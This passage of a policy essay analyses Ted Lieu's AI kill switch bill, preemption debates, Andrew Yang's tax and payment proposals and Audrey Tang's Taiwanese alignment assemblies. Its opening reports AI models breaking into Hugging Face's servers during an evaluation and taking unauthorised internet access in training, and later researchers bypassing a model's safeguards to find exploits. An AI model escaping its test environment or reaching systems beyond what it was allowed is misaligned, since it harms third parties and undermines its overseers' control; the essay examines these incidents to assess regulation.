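The bill's exclusion for testing is the biggest obstacle to applying it to the Hugging Face breach. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted OpenAI's public statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", and a company lawyer would start there. The secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were never part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the models were still trying to pass their test when they broke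 in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes unauthorised internet access during training runs in May. Training is not clearly testing, so that earlier conduct may be easier to bring under the bill than the breach. Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents counted, but the bill lets it update only the definitions of companies and systems, so Congress would have to fix the exclusion.

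The other possible gap concerns systems that a company doesn't offer to others. A research model that OpenAI kept for internal use was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lieu's office blamed by name, was also involved. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The text is slightly broader, because it defines a covered *system* only by the cost of computing and puts the third-party condition in the definition of a covered *company*. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies as a covered company through the models it sells, so it could have duties for any system that cost more than $100 million in computing, including internal ones. A court might instead hold that the duties apply only to the products that brought the company under the bill. Under either reading, the bill wouldn't cover a laboratory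 that kept every model internal.

So the breach is probably not covered, mainly because of the testing exclusion. Adding one sentence could fix that, for example by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test. The exclusion does serve a good purpose, because companies deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might look less hard if they had to file a federal report every time they succeeded.

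Even if the bill had covered the breach, it would not have prevented it. The models were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. OpenAI then began stopping the tests without a government order. A shutdown mechanism is no help until someone detects the problem, and the bill requires no monitoring. The 15-day reporting deadline would have added little, since OpenAI told the public within two days of the alarm. Independent audits seem a better remedy for this failure. DW reported that six lawmakers from both parties had proposed them for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

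### Emergency powers and the risk of the switch itself

The other episode Lieu's office cited supports his case better. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. Roll Call explained that the order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

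Lieu (2026) concluded in *AI is already too powerful* that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". Officials had used a trade rule never meant for AI, with no defined threshold of risk and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. A law written in advance would settle who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal. This is the best argument for the bill, and it holds even if the shutdown power is never used. A known procedure would also let companies prepare.

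But the bill might not have applied in June. The secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", and a model that helps a user find security flaws after the user has bypassed its safeguards isn't pursuing a goal of its own. Unless someone had used the model to cause deaths or very large losses, no incident on the bill's list had happened. Lieu wrote that the government could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", and that it would shut a model down only when milder measures wouldn't be enough. The bill covers fewer cases than he described, and although it calls for a proportionate response, it doesn't require the secretary to try milder measures first. It also leaves the export controls in place, so a future administration could improvise again.

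A security engineer might object that a mandatory shutdown mechanism is itself a weakness. Anyone who seized it could switch off a service that hospitals, banks and power companies depended on. An attacker might not need to break in if a convincing fake order would work. In 2021, hackers posing as police officers used forged emergency requests to obtain customer data from Apple and Meta. A hostile government official could also issue a genuine order, and the bill offers little protection against that in the first five days.

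How serious this is depends on who holds the switch. The bill gives the government no direct control over any model, because the company keeps the mechanism and carries out the order. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, so the added danger comes mostly from the new channel between CISA and the company. That channel needs strong authentication, which the bill does not require. The bill asks CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and to publish voluntary standards, but the standards are due up to three months after the binding rule. If people have downloaded a model, the developer has no switch to protect. Requiring one in every copy would create the weakness that the objection describes, so CISA should avoid such a mandate.

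The bill's supporters include several names from the 2023 letters. Mark Beall, who signed the extinction statement as a former Pentagon official, backed the bill as president of The AI Policy Network, and a representative of the Future of Life Institute also endorsed it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. Lieu spoke of "catastrophic harm", not extinction. His office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, although it is easy to agree that people should be able to turn off a dangerous machine.

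### A federal floor or a ceiling

Lieu and Obernolte have since disagreed over preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state required reports in three, the state could keep its stricter deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

Lieu accepts in principle that federal AI rules can preempt state ones. In December 2025 he said they could do so once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". After President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, Lieu's office answered that only Congress could create such a federal framework. By November 2026 he was saying he would reject any bill that stopped states from going beyond the federal standard. The kill switch bill is consistent with this, since it expressly overrides only those state laws that might force the release of companies'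 confidential reports.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took the opposite approach. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would have preempted state rules for three years. Trahan then moved closer to Lieu's position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised version that would displace only state laws less protective than the federal one. No bill text had followed by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported, and Lieu was drafting his own testing, auditing and disclosure bill, which would set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

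Companies want preemption mainly so that they can follow one set of rules. Lieu appealed to that wish on 9 November when he asked industry whether it wanted "the federal government to do it" or 50 states. A federal floor would not give companies the single set of rules his question seems to offer, because each state could still add to it. It would guarantee a minimum in states that have passed nothing, which is worth having but benefits the public more than developers. A federal ceiling would be much riskier, because Congress has yet to pass a general law on frontier AI, and no state could make up for a federal standard that turned out too weak.

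### Lieu's promotion and the bill's prospects

House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus by acclamation on 18 November 2026. He moves up from vice chair to the party's fourth-highest post in the House, according to Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026). He will become the first Asian American caucus chair when the new Congress begins in January, according to Daily Bruin's *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026). Democrats will then control the House. The caucus chair runs the party's meetings and helps shape its message, but the Speaker and majority leader decide which bills reach the floor.

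Lieu wanted the kill switch bill passed before then, in the short session after the November elections. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and no vote had been reported by early December. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) described Democrats as seeing the rapid growth of AI as a reason to act once they take over. If the bill doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, it will lapse, as both of Lieu's 2023 bills did, and he will have to introduce it again.

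## What Andrew Yang and Audrey Tang did after signing

Unlike Lieu, who could introduce bills, Andrew Yang holds no public office and has never won an election. By 2026 he was running Noble Mobile, a phone company. Audrey Tang signed as a minister whose department could consult the public and draft a law.

### Why Yang signed the pause letter

Yang was worried about AI years before he signed the letter. In Seattle magazine's podcast *Andrew Yang* (2026), he traced the worry to 2015, when he read *Raising the Floor* by the union leader Andy Stern. Stern expected technology to eliminate his members' jobs, and he wanted someone to run for president on a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Over lunch in 2017, Yang asked Stern who was going to run, and since nobody was, Yang ran himself. Friends in Silicon Valley had already told him that companies would automate millions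 of jobs in call centres and shops, and eventually driving.

Yang discussed call centres again in April 2023, when Vanham (2023) interviewed him about the letter for *'You can't trust A.I.'*. He thought ChatGPT could replace the 2 million Americans who work in them, and that GPT-5, not yet released, could make a good deal of education and employment obsolete. He also worried that even developers sometimes can't explain how a system reached a result, which left companies to "use it and hope for the best". He wanted the six-month pause to be used for "meaningful conversations" about AI's impact.

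That purpose is looser than the letter's, which was to write safety protocols. It also doesn't fit his main worry well, because six months is long enough for a public discussion, but millions of displaced workers would need help for years. Yang seems to have known this, since he also asked for ways to help people into new work. He expected governments to provide them because companies are "not in the business of employing lots of people".

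Yang wanted a pause, though many of the researchers who signed had little faith in one. That same month, in Fox Business' *Former presidential candidate warns AI could ‘destroy us’*, he called Elon Musk "spot on in calling for a pause" and said this was why he joined the letter. He said AI could "destroy us at the high end", but his examples of the worst that could happen were mass identity theft, calls that imitate a relative's voice, and an unwarranted military conflict, the only one of the three that could come near the danger in the extinction statement.

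### An objection to the pause

The science writer Ronald Bailey criticized the letter the day after Yang's name became news, in the Reason article *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* The letter said developers should wait until they were confident that a powerful system's effects would be positive. Bailey thought this required nearly perfect foresight, which people don't have. He cited failed expert predictions of mass famine in the 1970s and of disaster from declining oil production after 2006. He preferred OpenAI's approach of releasing weaker systems and learning from mistakes. He argued that a moratorium would delay the benefits of AI and probably do little for safety, and that China seemed unlikely to join one.

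Bailey aimed one example at people like Yang, noting that microelectronics did not cause rising unemployment. But if people are bad at predicting disasters, optimists can't rule one out either, and the letter put the burden of proof on the companies building the systems.

Yang doesn't appear to have answered Bailey directly. The closest he came was telling Fox Business that AI companies are in a race, have every incentive to go as fast as possible and are therefore likely to do harm. Trial and error works only if companies stop to learn from their errors, and a company that expects a rival to overtake it may not stop. At a conference in June 2026, covered in Fortune's *Andrew Yang* (2026), he raised a second difficulty by asking whether the damage from AI could be reversed. Neither point deals with China. A national rule can slow all of a country's AI companies at once, but it can't slow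 a foreign competitor.

### An AI agency and a different way of voting

Yang wanted a lasting institution as well as a pause. In POLITICO's *5 questions for Andrew Yang* (2023), published three days after Lieu introduced the commission bill, he called for a dedicated AI agency with "nimble" regulators in direct touch with the companies that build and use the technology. He was ready to create it without waiting for a commission like Lieu's to study the question. Close contact would help regulators keep up, but it would also give companies more chances to influence them, and Yang suggested no safeguard against this.

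When asked what the government should be doing about technology, Yang began with ranked-choice voting and nonpartisan primaries, the two reforms that the Forward Party campaigns for, and mentioned the agency second. Under ranked-choice voting, voters list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those votes to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone wins. In a nonpartisan primary, all candidates compete on one ballot and all voters can take part.

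The connection with AI is politicians' incentives. Many seats in Congress are safe for one party, so that party's primary effectively decides who wins. Few people vote in these primaries, and the most partisan voters have a lot of influence. A member can ignore AI for years without losing the seat. Yang argued that members would have more reason to make good policy, on technology and everything else, if they had to appeal to the whole electorate. He joked that Washington was on a "25-year tape delay" and blamed the present system for Congress's failure to regulate social media.

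This is a reasonable account of why Congress is slow, but a weak plan for AI. Under new voting rules, good AI policy would help a politician only if voters care about AI when they vote. The rules also have to pass state by state. In March 2026 Yang repeated a forecast he had heard at an AI conference, that the next six months would bring more change than the previous ten years. If he believed it, he should have expected electoral reform to arrive far too late for the systems he was worried about.

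Yang has grown more critical of Congress. In *Andrew Yang warns US 'not doing enough' to prepare for AI's impact* (Miller, 2024), he pointed to deepfake videos already in circulation. By June 2026 he was calling the country's leadership on AI "pathetic".

### Yang's proposals of 2026

Yang's main proposal in 2026 was to move taxes from workers to machines. He argued that taxes discourage whatever is taxed, so a government that expects jobs to disappear shouldn't tax employment (Angelo, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, March 2026).

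Yang gave more detail on his argument on CNBC on 4 June, according to Richmond (2026) in *AI CEO On CNBC*. He said companies were going to spend roughly $1 trillion on data centres and other AI infrastructure. To earn that back, AI would have to save its business customers hundreds of billions of dollars, and he said those savings could only come from cutting staff. Asked whether employers were hiring fewer beginners because of AI, he replied that "the easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet". Using the word "we", he said junior analysts and engineers were already being replaced.

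The premise is too strong, because AI companies can also make money from new products or from customers who produce more with the same staff. National figures also hadn't shown the upheaval he predicted in 2023. US unemployment was 4.4 percent in February 2026, six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. But if employers mostly respond to AI by not hiring beginners, the overall rate could understate the damage considerably, because new entrants are a small part of the workforce.

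Yang also said that "almost half" of what an employer spends on a young worker never reaches the worker. He gave figures of 7 to 10 percent for payroll taxes and 8 to 11 percent for health care, which total at most 21 percent, so he was probably also counting the worker's own taxes. His comparison between workers and software still holds, since employers pay no payroll tax on software that replaces a worker.

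A harder problem is deciding what to tax. Zak Kidd, who founded the AI company AskHumans, told Angelo that once a company uses AI in its work, it is difficult to separate the AI's part from human judgement. Kidd would instead tax humanoid robots, with a fee for each task they take over. In his example, a hotel replaces a housekeeper who costs $28 an hour with a robot that costs $2, so it could pay a tax and still save money. This would cover robots that clean rooms, but not software that replaces the analysts and call centre workers Yang worries about. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, would be easier to collect because AI companies already count them for billing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a 3 percent token tax, according to Richmond. It would not cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

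At 3 percent it would also raise very little compared with taxes on labour. Federal income tax brought in $2.6 trillion in 2025, and people earning $100,000 or less paid about 15 percent of it ($390 billion). Replacing their share alone with a 3 percent tax would take $13 trillion of AI sales a year. Microsoft's AI sales were running at $37 billion a year, on which the tax would raise about $1.1 billion. To replace that income tax revenue, Yang would need a much higher rate, a much broader tax or a much bigger AI industry.

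His plan to give money to families has the same gap. On 18 August, Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026) presented a $15,000 payment as his response to the economic disruption from AI. The cost depends on who counts as a family. Paying all of the roughly 130 million American households would cost nearly $2 trillion each time, while paying only the roughly 33 million families with children under 18 would cost about $500 billion. Given Yang's other proposals, an AI tax is the natural source of funding, but a rate of around 3 percent couldn't cover even the cheaper version.

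His better-known plan, which he was still defending in February according to *STIMULUS UPDATE* (2026), would pay every adult $1,000 a month. When he ran on it in 2019, an economist told PolitiFact that it would distribute well over $2 trillion a year, about 10 percent of the country's output. Yang planned to pay for part of it with savings on welfare and a value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production. Together, these would have reduced the net cost to about 3.3 percent of output. The tax would have applied to nearly everything people buy, a far larger base than that of a tax on AI.

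None of these measures would make an AI system safer. In September 2026 Yang called for measures aimed at the systems themselves, including a kill switch, liability rules and waiting periods. Lieu had introduced his kill switch bill two months earlier, and the Future of Life Institute had included liability on its list in 2023. Of the three, waiting periods are the closest to the pause Yang endorsed in 2023.

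### Why Tang signed the extinction statement

Tang signed mainly to make people aware of how little they knew about AI risks, and concern about jobs had little to do with it. In an interview with the podcast Doom Debates (2026), Tang started with the example of COVID. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS in 2003 and spent the following years debating questions such as masks and contact tracing. It reported only seven COVID deaths in 2020. Tang took pandemics and nuclear war very seriously and wanted people to know that, by comparison, they knew "almost nothing about the actual shape of AI risks". When the drafters got in touch, Tang first thought the statement could also mention other dangers, such as climate change.

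So Tang signed mainly because the risk was unknown, rather than known to be high. Liron Shapira, the podcast's host, asked for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Tang answered "not a number", the error a computer gives for an undefined calculation, and explained that risk is capability divided by visibility. Capability is growing, but researchers can't reliably interpret what happens inside today's models, so visibility is close to zero and the result is undefined. When pressed for a range, Tang said 0 to 100 percent.

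The formula confuses danger with uncertainty about danger. When nobody can see inside a model, people are less sure how dangerous it is, but the model itself is no more dangerous. Tang's conclusion can stand without the formula, since anyone who can't rule out a 50 percent chance of extinction has plenty of reason to make it a priority. It is harder to accept that Tang wouldn't even say the chance was above 1 percent, while putting the chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity by 2100 at around 50 percent. On another occasion Tang described AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons as being "of similar risk level" and placed climate change above them all, but someone who has no idea how large a risk is can't rank it.

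Tang doesn't think extinction is a good basis for a political programme, because when prevention works, nothing happens, and politicians gradually stop paying for it. Tang told Doom Debates that few would have kept funding stronger cockpit doors before September 2001. Tang thinks governments should instead invest in things that bring benefits every year, such as lower polarisation and better public cooperation. Tang says these would also help a society cope with AI: "We still avert extinction as a side effect."

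### The 2024 assembly on online fraud

Taiwan's alignment assemblies are the main example of this approach. These are structured public deliberations meant to find out what people want from AI and pass it on to governments or developers. In 2023, Tang's ministry began working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology.

The best-known one, in March 2024, dealt with fraud. Facebook and YouTube users in Taiwan kept seeing advertisements in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, recommended cryptocurrency or shares. The videos were deepfakes, and people lost millions of dollars. Yet polls showed that most people wanted the government to stay away from censorship, so the ministry couldn't simply start removing content. Tang described to Doom Debates what it did instead:

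1. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, describing the problem and asking what to do about it.
2. Thousands volunteered. About 450 took part, selected to resemble Taiwan's population.
3. They met in 45 online video rooms of ten. An idea could leave a room only if its author had convinced the other nine.
4. Language models combined the best ideas from all the rooms.
5. At least 85 percent of participants agreed with the resulting package, and Tang said the rest could live with it.
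6. The ministry took the results to legislators, had a draft law by May and saw it pass in July.

Random invitations are much better than an open website, which mostly attracts people with strong opinions. But only people who answered a text message from the government could be selected, so those who distrust the government or ignore such messages are probably missing. Matching the sample by age or region doesn't correct for that.

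One room proposed that platforms label every advertisement as a probable scam until someone vouches for it with a digital signature. Participants also wanted platforms to be liable if they ignored the rules. One suggestion for companies that still refused to comply was to slow the connection to their videos by 1 percent more each day.

The first two proposals became law in some form. Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act requires large platforms to verify who is advertising and can make them share liability for victims' losses. Verification replaced the warning label. Advertisers must now prove their identity before placing an ad aimed at Taiwan, and Tang said most scammers give up at that point. Tang also said that "everything passed" by July, but that is too general to establish whether the daily slowdown was included.

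Most of this account comes from Tang, who has an obvious interest in the method's success. Tang's claim that deepfake advertisements had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan by 2025 looks too strong. In May of that year the ministry fined Meta, Facebook's owner, because some advertisements didn't fully disclose who was behind them. Legislators might well have passed a similar law without the assembly, since hardly anyone defends fraud. Shapira suggested that the assembly's ideas were fairly obvious, and Tang replied that this was the aim, because a good compromise should sound obvious once people hear it. The assembly's more likely contribution was to show that people who disliked censorship would accept identity checks. Tang left the ministry two months before the vote, so the proposal didn't depend on its best-known supporter being in office.

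### What a fraud assembly can show about extinction risk

Four months from public consultation to law is very fast, especially compared with Lieu's two 2023 bills, which never left committee. But fraud suited the method unusually well. Participants had seen the advertisements and could judge the harm themselves, and the legislature could change the law if it worked badly. Taiwan could also set conditions for Facebook, because Facebook wanted to sell advertising there.

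Extinction risk has none of these features. Nobody has experienced it, and a mistake may be impossible to correct. The companies that build the most powerful models are mostly in the United States and China, where a Taiwanese advertising rule does not apply. Taiwan has some influence over them because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the assembly did not address chips.

Another problem is that the rule about convincing nine other people clearly favours mild measures. If each person had a 70 percent chance of accepting a proposal, regardless of what the others thought, all nine would accept it only about 4 percent of the time. If people proposed it in all 45 rooms, it would get out of about two. With a 90 percent chance, it would get out of about 17. The real odds are better than this because discussion changes minds, but a ban on training more powerful models would still rarely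 get through, even if most of the country wanted one. The method is therefore good for finding laws that few people will fight, but it is a poor way to measure support for drastic ones.

Assemblies can deal with AI more directly. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The exercise covered how a model should behave but not whether a company should build a more dangerous one, which is the question behind both 2023 letters.

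Tang would answer that the habit of cooperating carries over from one threat to the next. Taiwan's experience with SARS and then COVID is good evidence for this, but the two diseases are closely related and many of the same measures work against both. Scam advertisements and a system that humans can't control have much less in common. Shapira made a similar point when he compared local defences against superintelligence to wearing a hard hat in a nuclear war.

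### Tang's work since leaving the ministry

Tang is now Taiwan's ambassador-at-large for cyberspace governance, a role that involves advising governments and societies on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other changes that AI brings. Tang promotes "civic AI", systems that schools and communities can inspect and adjust themselves, partly to stop a few large companies and states from holding all the power. Another of Tang's projects, Green Earth, began with the social network Bluesky. Green Earth lets users say in plain words what they want to see, and it moves posts that connect opposing camps to the top of their feeds.

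Taiwan's defences against fraud show how Tang expects governance to keep up with AI. People report new kinds of scam on a public website, while an AI system recognises familiar ones, asks the celebrity shown in a video whether it is genuine and has fakes taken down automatically. Tang wants communities to train many such systems, so that protection improves as attacks do. This assumes that the defending systems stay under control and roughly keep pace with the attacks, which Shapira doubted.

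At Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tang and Caroline Green have developed the *6-Pack of Care*, a set of principles for a world of many interacting AI agents. Under these principles, developers should listen to people, keep promises, check both the process and the results, look for solutions that benefit everyone and keep systems as local as possible. These aims are sensible, but the principles don't specify who would stop a developer that ignored them.

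Tang's most demanding idea was that AI needs an architecture whose inner state people can inspect, "as a condition of deployment". Tang mentioned it almost in passing on Doom Debates, during the exchange about probabilities, just after saying that nobody can reliably interpret today's leading models. Taken literally, the condition would keep all of those models off the market until researchers can interpret them, whereas the pause letter would have left existing products alone.
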